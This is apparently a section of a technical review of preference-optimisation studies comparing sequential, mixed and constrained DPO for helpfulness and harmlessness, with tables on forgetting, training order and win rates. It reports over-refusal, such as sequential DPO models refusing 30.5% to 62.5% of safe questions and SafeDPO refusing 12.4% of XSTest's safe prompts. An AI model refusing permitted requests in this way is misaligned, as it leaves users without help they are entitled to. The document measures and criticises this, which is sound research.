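Harmlessness training lowers helpfulness even in a model that has had no helpfulness training. On HH-RLHF, it cut the mean helpfulness margin by 0.508 in the original model and by 0.503 in the model that had just completed a helpfulness stage. The second drop is forgetting in the sense that an earlier objective declined. But because it was no larger than the first, it looks more like a conflict between the two datasets than like the model losing what it learned in stage 1. Helpfulness training, in turn, cut the harmlessness margin by 0.362 in the original model and by 0.218 after a harmlessness stage.

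If each dataset had the same effect regardless of what came before it, the final margin would be the sum of the two datasets' effects on the original model. For helpfulness on HH-RLHF, this sum is 0.731 − 0.508 = 0.223, and the actual final margins are 0.228 and 0.283. The following comparison covers all eight objectives and includes the final accuracies.

| Objective | Sum of separate effects | Final margin, as first stage | Final margin, as second stage | Final accuracy, as first stage | Final accuracy, as second stage |
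|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 61.4 | 59.7 |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 55.4 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer2 verbosity | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 | 80.1 | 83.9 |
| HelpSteer2 coherence | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 57.0 | 59.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback instruction-following | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
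| UltraFeedback honesty | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 | 84.1 | 86.0 |

The sum comes within 15% of the final margin in 12 of the 16 cases and within 28% in the rest. Some of this agreement is true by definition, since the margin against the original model is always the change in stage 1 plus the change in stage 2. But a dataset need not move a trained model about as far as it moves the original one. In practice, then, the results roughly match the ideal case, in which the scores from successive stages add together. The fit also suggests a low-compute check before a second stage, which is training a specialist model on the new data alone and measuring its effect on the old objective.

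Bhandari and colleagues did not run mixed DPO on the same pairs, so their results can't show how much of the decline on the first objective comes from adding another objective and how much comes from adding it in a separate stage.

### The difference between the two orders is small

Six of the eight objectives end with both a higher margin and a higher accuracy when trained last, although the advantage is sometimes tiny. The exceptions are harmlessness on HH-RLHF and on PKU-SafeRLHF, so on these two datasets, training on harmlessness first and helpfulness second gives higher results on both objectives. The gain is 1.7 points for harmlessness and 2.4 points for helpfulness on HH-RLHF, and 0.5 and 1.3 points on PKU-SafeRLHF.

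These gaps are too small to support a rule about order. With 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 points for one result and about 2.2 for the difference between two independent results. The largest order effect on final accuracy in the table, 3.8 points for verbosity, is only about 1.6 standard errors by this rough calculation. Both orders use the same test pairs, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise. But Bhandari and colleagues list a single random seed, so chance differences between training runs add an unknown amount of error.

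By contrast, the 10.7-point fall in helpfulness on HH-RLHF is nearly five standard errors, so the limited number of test pairs cannot plausibly explain it. The evidence that this run lost helpfulness is much stronger than the evidence that either order avoids the loss. This agrees with Wachi and colleagues, whose constrained method gave mostly similar results in both orders.

### Margins, accuracy and individual pairs

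When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23 while accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. A hypothetical example with ten pairs shows how this can happen. Suppose seven pairs have a margin of +1 after stage 1 and three have −0.3, so the mean is 0.61 and the accuracy is 70%. If stage 2 leaves six pairs at +4 and four at −3, the mean rises to 1.2 and the accuracy falls to 60%.

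Harmlessness training on this dataset probably has this effect because it changes margins by large amounts. The helpfulness margin can grow very large when the more helpful answer is also the safer one, and fall sharply when it is the less safe one. The model trained only on harmlessness fits this explanation, with a mean helpfulness margin of 0.76 and an accuracy of 51.4%. A developer who looked only at the mean would conclude that safety training had improved helpfulness.

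To follow individual pairs, Bhandari and colleagues used another measure, a margin calculated without a reference model. It is the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer. They sorted the pairs by their margin after stage 1 and split them into quarters. In the table, a positive number means that the margin rose during stage 2.

| First objective | Pairs whose margin rose | Lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter |
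|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | 47.5% | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | 39.3% | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 |
| HelpSteer2 verbosity | 60.9% | −0.011 | +0.005 | +0.016 | +0.083 |
| HelpSteer2 coherence | 43.1% | +0.035 | +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness | 71.8% | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | 51.3% | +0.017 | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.064 |
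| UltraFeedback instruction-following | 80.8% | +0.106 | +0.104 | +0.240 | +0.805 |
| UltraFeedback honesty | 78.3% | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 |

Many pairs improve even when an objective declines on average. After harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs had a higher margin than before, and the biggest losses were among the pairs that the model had separated most clearly. Sorting the pairs by their margin after stage 1 could produce part of this pattern by itself. Some pairs are in the highest quarter because stage 1 happened to push them unusually far, and further training of any kind tends to bring them back towards the average. Coherence shows the typical signs of this regression to the mean, with margins rising in the lowest quarter and falling in the highest. Sorting the pairs by their margin in the original model would reduce the problem.

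UltraFeedback has the opposite pattern. Its highest quarter of pairs received 64% of the total gain for instruction-following and 77% for honesty. These pairs already had wide margins, which helps explain why the mean reward margin for instruction-following rose from 8.2 to 15.1 while accuracy rose by less than three points.

Whether the model forgot any of the verbosity objective depends on the measure. The reward margin and accuracy both fell during coherence training, but the per-token margin rose on 60.9% of pairs. The reward margin sums log-probabilities over the whole answer, so a small change per token affects it more in a long answer than in a short one. Verbosity pairs probably differ a good deal in length, so it is unsurprising that the two measures disagree.

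### What the gradients and adapter weights can show

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether forgetting happens because the new objective pushes the weights in the opposite direction to the old one. During stage 2, they compared the gradient from the current training batch with the gradient from a fixed batch of first-stage pairs. The cosine between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The average cosine ranged from −0.007 to +0.028 across the eight runs. They conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause and propose indirect drift in the weights instead, though they call the evidence suggestive.

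The measurement covers only five to eight steps in each run. More seriously, it could fail to detect a conflict between gradients, since it failed to detect strong agreement on UltraFeedback. Training on instruction-following there also teaches honesty, and vice versa, so the two gradients should agree, but their average cosines were +0.004 and −0.001. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and in a space of 84 million adapter weights, two noisy vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular. Comparing two batches from the same dataset would show how high the cosine can get under these conditions.

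A small cosine also doesn't rule out a real effect, because slight conflicts with the old objective can add up over the 281 updates of HH-RLHF training.

Bhandari and colleagues also compared the saved adapters by joining each adapter's weights into one vector. They found that stage 2 moved this vector by 4.5% to 16.1% of its length, almost exactly at right angles to the stage 1 vector. The length of the stage 1 vector is suspiciously constant, between 48.8 and 49.4 in every run, even though the runs differ greatly in data, number of steps and resulting margins.

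Random initialization probably explains this. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the documentation for the adapter library used in these experiments, the default is to fill one of an adapter's two thin matrices, A, with random numbers and the other, B, with zeros. The study's vector includes both. PyTorch has code for the same kind of initialization, and its settings give each entry of A a variance of $1/(3n)$, where $n$ is the number of columns. A has 32 rows in this study, so its squared entries should add up to about 32/3. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with seven adapted matrices in each, or 224 in total. The expected length before any training is therefore

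$$\sqrt{224 \times \tfrac{32}{3}} \approx 48.9$$

All eight reported lengths are within 1.2% of this value. If the inference is right, the stage 1 vector consists almost entirely of random initial weights, and comparing stage 2 with it reveals little about what stage 1 learned. If the HH-RLHF model moved about as far in stage 1 as in stage 2, and stage 2 exactly reversed stage 1, the cosine would be only about −0.09, because the random weights would dominate. The reported −0.007 is evidence against a complete reversal, but a partial one remains possible. The 9% movement on HH-RLHF may also be as large as the entire change the model learned in stage 1. Subtracting the initial weights before comparing the two stages would give a much better test.

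### When safety training comes before ordinary tasks

People often advise putting safety training last so that nothing later can undo it. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) provide evidence for this in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, although they used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers instead of comparing two. They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on one capability task and one safety task, in both orders, for 100 steps per task, and repeated every run with three seeds.

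The capability tasks were ARC (school science), CommonsenseQA and its yes/no successor, CommonsenseQA 2.0. The safety tasks were ToxiGenQA, where the model labels statements as toxic or not; BBQ, which tests for social bias in multiple-choice questions; and SaFeRDialogues, where the model must respond gracefully to criticism of an unsafe remark. In all nine combinations, the safety task lost more accuracy when trained first than the capability task did when trained first. The average loss was 17.9 points for safety tasks and 3.8 points for capability tasks.

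The final results also favour training on safety last, although this lowers capability somewhat. Averaged over the nine combinations, models that finished with safety training scored 95.5% on safety and 65.7% on capability, while models that finished with capability training scored 77.6% and 69.2%. Each kind of task scored higher when it came last, but the difference was 17.9 points for safety and only 3.5 for capability.

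The losses range from 0.8 points for SaFeRDialogues to 46.9 points for BBQ, both after CommonsenseQA. Answer format may account for much of this variation. BBQ, ARC and CommonsenseQA all use letters as answers, and BBQ accuracy fell to 54.6% after ARC and 51.2% after CommonsenseQA, but only to 84.5% after the yes/no task. Accuracy on ToxiGenQA, which has two possible labels, fell furthest after the yes/no task, to 53.1%. The correct choice on many BBQ questions is that the context doesn't provide enough information, whereas ARC and CommonsenseQA questions always have a definite answer, so training on those two tasks may have taught the model to always pick one.

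When Ung and colleagues returned to the safety task for a third stage, training on just 5% of its data nearly restored the original accuracy. This fast recovery also suggests that training on the capability task had overridden a way of responding more than it had erased knowledge.

Ung and colleagues themselves propose an explanation based on the shape of the loss. If the model is at a minimum of the first task's loss, a small change in the weights $\Delta\theta$ raises that loss by about

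$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The same change does more damage at a sharp minimum than at a flat one. This also shows how an update at right angles to the old gradient can cause forgetting. They found sharper minima for ToxiGenQA and BBQ than for the capability tasks, and sharpness explained 85% of the variance in average forgetting. That regression has only six tasks, so the high figure is less impressive than it sounds. A higher learning rate in the second stage, which moves the weights further, also increased forgetting, as the formula predicts.

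Accuracy losses again varied by group, which the averages do not show. In all three ToxiGenQA sequences, the model lost the most accuracy on statements about Muslims. After training on CommonsenseQA 2.0, the loss for this group was 10.1 points larger than the average loss.

The DPO results do not show safety to be vulnerable in this way. On HH-RLHF, helpfulness declined more than harmlessness, and on PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness did not decline. The two studies differ in nearly every way that could matter, including the loss function and the tests. The DPO study started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had some safety training, while Ung and colleagues started with a model that had none. Their findings are a good reason to test safety again after any later fine-tuning, but they don't establish that safety should come last in a sequence of DPO stages.

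### Order within a single safety objective

Order can also matter when every pair serves the same objective. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on safety pairs, starting from versions whose refusal behaviour had been removed. Their method, Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs into three levels of difficulty, starts with the easiest, gradually adds harder ones, and updates the reference model between stages. They used three seeds and tested the models on harmful requests from three benchmarks that differ from the training data.

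Ordinary DPO on shuffled pairs left an average harmful response rate of 23.5%. Presenting the same pairs from easy to hard lowered it to 19.3%, and gradually widening the pool lowered it to 13.9%. The full method reached 9.9% with almost no over-refusal. Order helped, but most of the improvement depended on how Kumar and colleagues sampled the pairs and updated the reference model. The full method also produced margins about 2.5 times as large as ordinary DPO, so part of its advantage may come from moving further from the original model, which a lower beta can also achieve.

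The study gives two reasons for caution in interpreting the HH-RLHF results. First, results for one of the models, Qwen3-8B, varied widely across seeds. Its harmful response rate on one benchmark after ordinary DPO averaged 45.9% with a standard deviation of 10.3 points, so conclusions from a single run are risky. Second, accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor guide to behaviour. The full method raised it by only 1.1 to 2.7 points over ordinary DPO, while the rate of harmful answers to unfamiliar requests fell by more than half. Two training orders with nearly equal held-out accuracy could therefore still produce models that answer quite differently.

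## Sequential, mixed and constrained training compared on generated answers

Held-out pairs test how a model ranks existing answers, but users see only the answers it writes. Two research groups trained models on helpfulness and safety in stages and had GPT-4 judge the answers the models generated. Wachi and colleagues tested SACPO, which keeps the DPO loss and adjusts only beta in the second stage. Lou and colleagues tested Sequential Preference Optimization (SPO), published at AAAI 2025, which adds a term for the earlier objective to the second-stage loss. They also ran plain sequential DPO and a form of mixed DPO for comparison.

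### How SPO keeps the earlier objective in the loss

SPO starts with ordinary DPO, which turns the starting model $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$. The second stage looks for the model with the highest average of the new score $r_2$, subject to two limits. The model must stay within a set KL divergence of $\pi_1$, and its average $r_1$ must stay above a threshold. With a multiplier for each limit, the problem becomes

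$$\max_{\pi_2}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_2(x,y) + \alpha\, r_1(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_1)$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the earlier score (and has nothing to do with the dataset weights $\alpha_i$ in the mixed loss). This is the RLHF problem again, with a combined score and with $\pi_1$ as the reference, so the solution has the same form:

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big((\alpha\, r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y))/\beta\big)$$

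Solving for the new score gives $r_2 = \beta \log(\pi_2/\pi_1) - \alpha r_1$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The first stage already provides $r_1$ as $\beta \log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$ plus another such term, so SPO needs no separate reward model. The prompt terms cancel in the Bradley-Terry difference, which leaves the loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\phi_2 - \alpha\beta\phi_1\big), \qquad \phi_i = \log\frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y_l \mid x)}$$

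The answer $y_w$ is the one preferred in the second dataset. The first term, $\beta\phi_2$, is the usual reward margin against $\pi_1$. The margin for the same pair from the first stage is $\beta\phi_1$, which stays fixed during the second stage. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes $\beta\phi_1$ and leaves plain sequential DPO with an updated reference model, which Lou and colleagues use as a baseline.

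The gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta\phi_2 + \alpha\beta\phi_1)$. If helpfulness training has given answer A a lead of 2 over the refusal C, as in the earlier three-answer example, and the safety label prefers C, then $\beta\phi_1$ is −2. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the pair starts the second stage with a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.50. If the two labels agreed, it would start at 0.55. With $\alpha$ at 0.7, the two weights would be 0.20 and 0.80. SPO learns less from pairs that contradict the first stage and more from pairs that support it.

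In the ideal case, $r_1$ has a total weight of $1+\alpha$ in the final model. For the three answers, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, compared with 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27 for sequential DPO. Sequential DPO would reach the same model with a first-stage beta of 0.91 instead of 1. SACPO can also reach it by changing the betas of the two stages. A large gap between SPO and sequential DPO at a small $\alpha$ must therefore have another cause, such as very large first-stage margins or training far from the ideal.

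SPO computes $\phi_1$ on the second-stage pairs. Lou and colleagues used datasets that label the same pairs on every objective. This suits the method well because $\pi_1$ has trained directly on those pairs and the developer can reuse the first-stage log-probabilities. On data like HH-RLHF, where the objectives have separate prompts, $\phi_1$ would only measure how helpfulness training had generalised to safety prompts, and the loss would contain none of the earlier helpfulness prompts.

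### A dataset with added refusals

The main experiments use an altered version of PKU-SafeRLHF, described in *SPO* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the published paper. To make the test harder by increasing the contradiction between the objectives, Lou and colleagues took pairs with one harmless and one harmful answer and replaced the harmless answer with a stock sentence in which the assistant apologises and declines to provide any information. The safety label still prefers this answer, while the new helpfulness label always prefers the harmful one. The change affects 19% of the 26,878 pairs, so the safety label prefers the same short refusal in about 5,100 pairs.

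The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on the Alpaca instruction dataset. Each model trained for two epochs on helpfulness and then two on harmlessness, using LoRA adapters, a beta of 0.1 and, for SPO, an $\alpha$ of 0.1.

For the mixed baseline, Lou and colleagues gave each pair a single label that put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. If both answers were harmless, they chose the label at random. Unlike pooling the two sets of labels, this discards all information about which safe answer is more helpful. In the ideal case, a random label has a preference probability of 50%, so it pulls the margin to zero and discourages the model from moving towards the more helpful answer.

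GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers from 1 to 5 on understanding the user's intent, helpfulness, quality of language and safety. Tests of helpfulness used the average of the first three scores, and tests of harmlessness used the same average with safety in place of helpfulness. Lou and colleagues repeated each comparison with the answers in the opposite order and counted a tie as half a win. On 1,450 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 99.5% of the time on safety but only 63.7% of the time on helpfulness.

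### Win rates against SPO

The table gives SPO's win rate in per cent, so a value above 50 means SPO did better than the method in that column. HH-helpful and AlpacaEval measure helpfulness, while HH-harmless and the PKU-SafeRLHF test set measure harmlessness.

| Model size and test | Sequential DPO | Mixed DPO | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, HH-helpful | 81.5 | 87.3 | 47.9 | 64.6 |
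| 7B, AlpacaEval | 78.0 | 77.9 | 47.7 | 68.6 |
| 7B, HH-harmless | 41.9 | 57.7 | 63.3 | 48.1 |
| 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 40.5 | 55.4 | 65.8 | 46.3 |
| 13B, HH-helpful | 81.5 | 59.9 | 47.2 | 64.0 |
| 13B, AlpacaEval | 81.5 | 59.0 | 44.1 | 66.3 |
| 13B, HH-harmless | 57.5 | 58.6 | 76.1 | 51.8 |
| 13B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 54.3 | 60.0 | 77.6 | 51.0 |

SPO comes close to each specialist on its own objective and clearly beats it on the other. It also beats two reinforcement-learning methods that use separate reward models, on all four tests at both sizes.

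Sequential DPO did much worse than SPO on helpfulness, the first-stage objective. It was safer than SPO at 7B but lost to it on harmlessness at 13B. Lou and colleagues report that sequential DPO always gave extremely simple but harmless answers. The scoring helps explain how such answers could lose on harmlessness, since two thirds of the score comes from language quality and understanding of the user's intent.

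Forgetting alone cannot explain the helpfulness result. A model that completely forgot its first stage should resemble the harmlessness specialist, which never had a helpfulness stage. Yet SPO beat the specialist on only about 64% of HH-helpful questions, while it beat sequential DPO on 81.5%. The sequential model therefore seems to have ended up less helpful than a model trained only on harmlessness. It had twice as many epochs of preference training, and the long run on stock refusals may have become unstable in a way the additive theory does not cover.

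### What the results imply about sequential and mixed DPO

In these win-rate tests, sequential DPO and mixed DPO were each compared only with SPO, not with each other. The two can still be roughly compared if the win rates follow a Bradley-Terry model, with one strength for each method on each test. On HH-helpful at 7B, the odds of beating SPO are 18.5 to 81.5 for sequential DPO and 12.7 to 87.3 for mixed DPO. The ratio of these odds is 1.56, which gives an estimated win rate of 61% for sequential DPO over mixed DPO.

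At 7B, the same calculation gives 50% on AlpacaEval and about 65% on both harmlessness tests, so sequential DPO looks better overall. At 13B, the estimates are about 25% on the two helpfulness tests and 51% and 56% on the harmlessness tests, so the sequential model is far less helpful than the mixed one and only slightly safer, if at all. Judges' preferences do not have to fit a single scale, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But the helpfulness results change too much between model sizes to rank the two schedules from this experiment.

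It is also unclear how well a better mixed baseline would do. Keeping both the helpfulness and harmlessness labels for each pair would give mixed DPO about 53,800 comparisons. It would also allow both schedules to use the same number of updates. With two epochs per objective, the sequential model makes four passes over the pairs, whereas a mixed run with one combined label makes two if it follows the same rule. A fair test would also tune beta for each schedule. The sDPO experiment compared staged and pooled training on the same pairs, but its data held general preferences with no deliberate conflict, and it relied on benchmarks.

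### Refusals on safe questions

Lou and colleagues checked whether safety training made models refuse harmless requests. They trained 7B models on helpfulness for two epochs and on harmlessness for five, and asked them 200 safe questions from AlpacaEval after each harmlessness epoch. They identified refusals by typical phrases and by hand.

| Harmlessness epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
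| Sequential DPO, refusals | 62.5% | 30.5% | 41.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% |
| SPO, refusals | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The sequential model's over-refusal is severe, but it doesn't rise steadily with training. The rate halves between the first and second epochs, a drop of 32 points, and then climbs again. The limited number of questions cannot explain this drop, since the standard error of one rate is about 3.5 points with 200 questions. A developer who stopped after one epoch would have reported a far worse result than one who stopped after two.

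SPO trained on the same stock refusals and refused none of the questions. Its loss suggests that the earlier helpfulness training may be the reason. That training used the stock sentence as the rejected answer about 5,100 times per epoch, and a fixed sentence is easy to learn to reject. If it left the harmful answer ahead of the refusal by a margin of 50, then with $\alpha$ at 0.1 the pair would start the safety stage with a gradient weight of 0.7% instead of 50%, and SPO would barely train on it. The margin of 50 is a guess, but a large margin would explain how such a small $\alpha$ can nearly stop SPO from learning from the refusal pairs while having little effect on ordinary ones.

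### Changing alpha

Lou and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ in the second stage at 7B. They scored the answers with a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmlessness, both from the earlier Safe RLHF project. Higher is better in both rows, but their scales differ.

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.42 | 6.53 | 6.82 | 6.93 | 7.05 | 7.13 |
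| Harmlessness | 2.29 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.22 | −0.74 | −1.42 |

Nearly all of the gain in helpfulness comes as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.05. Raising it further to 0.7 adds only 0.60 to helpfulness and lowers harmlessness by 2.72. For a developer who cares about both, the useful range therefore seems to be at or below 0.1.

The jump at the start may occur because a small $\alpha$ stops the model from refusing too much, or because the run with $\alpha$ at 0 went unusually badly. Testing values between 0 and 0.05 and repeating the runs would help distinguish these explanations. So would a sequential baseline with a higher beta in the safety stage, which in theory shifts the balance towards helpfulness in much the same way.

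In the derivation, $\alpha$ is the multiplier that keeps the earlier reward above its threshold. The main experiments fix $\alpha$ at 0.1, so the model is not guaranteed to meet any particular threshold. Lou and colleagues propose a version that adjusts $\alpha$ during training to hold the earlier reward near a chosen level.

### The original dataset, in the opposite order

On the unaltered PKU-SafeRLHF data, Lou and colleagues trained the 7B model on harmlessness first and helpfulness second. SPO beat sequential DPO by 76.9% and 76.2% on the two harmlessness tests and by 53.1% and 56.3% on the two helpfulness tests.

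SPO's large advantage is again on the objective from the first stage, which suggests that the added refusals are not the only reason to protect that objective. But the two experiments differ in both data and order, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. SPO also trains on the earlier objective a second time, so it could beat sequential DPO even if the sequential model did not decline after its first stage.

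SPO's win rates against Alpaca, an open model without preference training, were 71.0% and 60.8% on the harmlessness tests. By the same odds calculation as before, sequential DPO would beat Alpaca on these tests about 42% and 33% of the time. Sequential DPO may therefore have ended up less safe than a model that had no safety stage, although Alpaca is built on an older base model.

This looks quite different from the results of Bhandari and colleagues, who found that harmlessness accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs was still near 96% after helpfulness training. The two studies used different starting models, dataset versions and betas. Bhandari and colleagues started with a model that had already had safety training, while Lou and colleagues started with one that had only been trained to follow instructions. The measurement method may also matter, because a model can still rank a clearly unsafe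 answer below a refusal while writing less careful answers itself.

### Four objectives in a row

With more than two stages, SPO adds a term for every earlier objective. Let $\ell_i$ be the change that stage $i$ makes to the log-probability of an answer. If every earlier objective has the same $\alpha$, the score that the model learns in stage $n$ is

$$r_n = \beta\big[\ell_n - \alpha\,\ell_{n-1} - \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{n-2} - \alpha(1-\alpha)^2\,\ell_{n-3} - \dots\big]$$

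up to a constant, with terms running back to $\ell_1$. In the ideal case, each new stage adds another $\alpha$ to the weight of every earlier objective. After four stages with $\alpha$ at 0.1, the weights would be 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, so the method favours whatever came first.

Lou and colleagues tested training in four stages with artificial objectives. They took 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and marked the preferred answers with a special token, a different one for each stage. The tokens for the other objectives appeared in both preferred and rejected answers with a probability of 10%. A model that satisfied all four objectives would put all four tokens in every answer.

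| Special token, in training order | Place in the answer | Sequential DPO | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Very beginning | 10.7% | 98.0% |
| Second | First half | 1.3% | 77.7% |
| Third | Second half | 0% | 64.7% |
| Fourth | Very end | 99.7% | 83.3% |
| All four together | | 0% | 50.3% |

These objectives do not contradict each other, as helpfulness and harmlessness can. In a later stage, the first token appears equally often in preferred and rejected answers, so an ideal sequential model would keep using it. The result is therefore stronger evidence of forgetting than a decline in helpfulness after safety training, which could be a fair compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness.

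The 10% of stray tokens also help SPO preserve the old objective. In about 9% of the pairs in a later stage, only the preferred answer has the first token, and in another 9% only the rejected one does. Sequential DPO weights both groups equally at the start, but SPO gives more weight to the group that supports the old objective, so each later stage continues to reward the token. Without this variation in the new data, the extra term would do much less to reinforce the token.

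MODPO, an extension of DPO that trains on several objectives in one stage, also produced no answers with all four tokens. Lou and colleagues note that it had very little data covering all four objectives, so this result does not show how well one-stage training works in general.

Another experiment used four real objectives from HelpSteer2, trained in the order helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. SPO's win rate against sequential DPO was 57.3% on helpfulness, 55.3% on correctness, 57.6% on coherence and 49.4% on verbosity. As with the tokens, sequential DPO did best on the last objective, but the gaps were far smaller. The objectives also overlap, and helpfulness and correctness overlap the most.

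### SPO against merged models

Lou and colleagues compared SPO with a model made by merging the DPO specialists for helpfulness and harmlessness. On the altered data, SPO won 79.0% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval but only 41.2% on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set. They suggest that the harmlessness specialist dominates the merged model because refusals follow a simpler pattern than helpful answers.

These figures are almost the same as SPO's results against sequential DPO at 7B, which were 78.0% and 40.5%. Sequential training therefore seems to have been no better than merging on this dataset, and both methods produced models that leaned heavily towards refusal. The result is different on HelpSteer2, where SPO's wins over the merged model were 66.2% on helpfulness, 67.7% on correctness, 73.5% on coherence and 53.3% on verbosity. All four are larger than its wins over sequential DPO, so the sequential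 model appears to be better than the merged one on real data with four related objectives.

Lou and colleagues also merged two reward models, each trained on one objective, and measured how often the result ranked held-out pairs correctly.

| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 67.1% | 37.1% |
| Harmlessness | 35.4% | 71.0% |
| Merged | 51.2% | 48.2% |

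They take the merged model's near-chance accuracy as a sign that merging fails when goals conflict, but a compromise between the goals would score roughly that on this data. When two labels on a pair contradict each other, any reward model gets one right and the other wrong, so its two accuracies on such pairs must add up to 100%. The sums here are 104.2%, 106.4% and 99.4%. If both tests use the same pairs, most of the labels must conflict, and no single ranking could have scored well on both.

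### SACPO on unaltered data

Wachi and colleagues got much better results with two DPO stages. They started with a reproduction of the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and used PKU-SafeRLHF data without added refusals.

They tried DPO in both stages and also tried replacing it in one stage with KTO, which learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. The first stage used a beta of 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for safety, and they tested a range of values for the second stage. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model.

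Wachi and colleagues used 129 harmless AlpacaEval questions to test helpfulness and 83 provocative questions to test safety. In early experiments with shared prompts, GPT-4 had rated safety-trained models as more helpful than the researchers thought they were. With so few questions, the standard error for a win rate near 50% is about 4.4 percentage points on the helpfulness questions and 5.5 on the safety questions.

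DPO on helpfulness followed by DPO on safety made the model much safer and only slightly less helpful. The resulting models were both safer and more helpful than those from Safe RLHF, which trains separate reward and safety models and then uses reinforcement learning. Changing beta in the second stage shifted the balance between helpfulness and safety, so a developer could choose the trade-off. KTO on helpfulness followed by DPO on safety also worked well, which shows that the stages can use different kinds of data. Using KTO instead of DPO for the safety stage gave significantly worse results, and Wachi and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

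Training order made little difference overall. The gap between the two orders was largest when safety came first and both stages used a beta of 0.01. The choice of betas may explain this gap more simply than limited capacity or optimisation error, because the two orders should agree only if each dataset has the same beta in both. The runs that started with helpfulness always trained it at 0.1, so none of them matches a run that trained helpfulness at 0.01. A fair comparison for helpfulness at 0.1 and then safety at 0.01 would be safety at 0.01 and then helpfulness at 0.1.

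The SPO experiments also include plain two-stage DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF with helpfulness first, but one study found a slight loss of helpfulness and the other a collapse into refusal. The stock refusals are the most obvious difference between the studies, and tuning the second-stage beta probably helped as well. Lou and colleagues kept beta at 0.1 for both stages of their sequential baseline, so they did not test the simplest way to improve it.

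Choosing the second-stage beta takes repeated training runs, and Wachi and colleagues also tested P-SACPO, a method that runs the safety stage only once. It trains a deliberately cautious model with a beta of 0.01, then averages that model's weights with those of the helpfulness model it started from. Giving the cautious model a 25%, 50% or 75% share of the average produced three compromises between helpfulness and safety without further training. This worked better than averaging two specialists trained separately. The cautious model has already been through helpfulness training, so averaging mainly undoes part of the safety stage instead of combining two unrelated changes.

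### One run on edited labels against two stages

Kim and colleagues compared SafeDPO, the single DPO run on labels edited for safety, with the two-stage SACPO models released by Wachi and colleagues. Unlike the mixed baseline in the SPO experiments, SafeDPO keeps the helpfulness label when both answers are safe.

They used XSTest, a benchmark with 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones and 200 unsafe prompts. One of the safe prompts is about how to kill someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the answers, and both full and partial refusals of safe prompts counted as over-refusal.

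| Method | Over-refusal on safe prompts | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness only | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness only | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| DPO on pairs with a safe preferred answer | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO eliminated harmful answers on this test but refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 6 (2.4%) for SACPO. This result is weak evidence about the effect of the number of stages, because SafeDPO aims for a stricter standard of safety than SACPO and started from a model with additional supervised training on PKU-SafeRLHF. SACPO's refusal rate is far below the 30.5% to 62.5% in the SPO experiments, even though XSTest uses prompts chosen to provoke unnecessary refusals. Two-stage DPO can clearly improve safety without refusing a large share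 of harmless requests.

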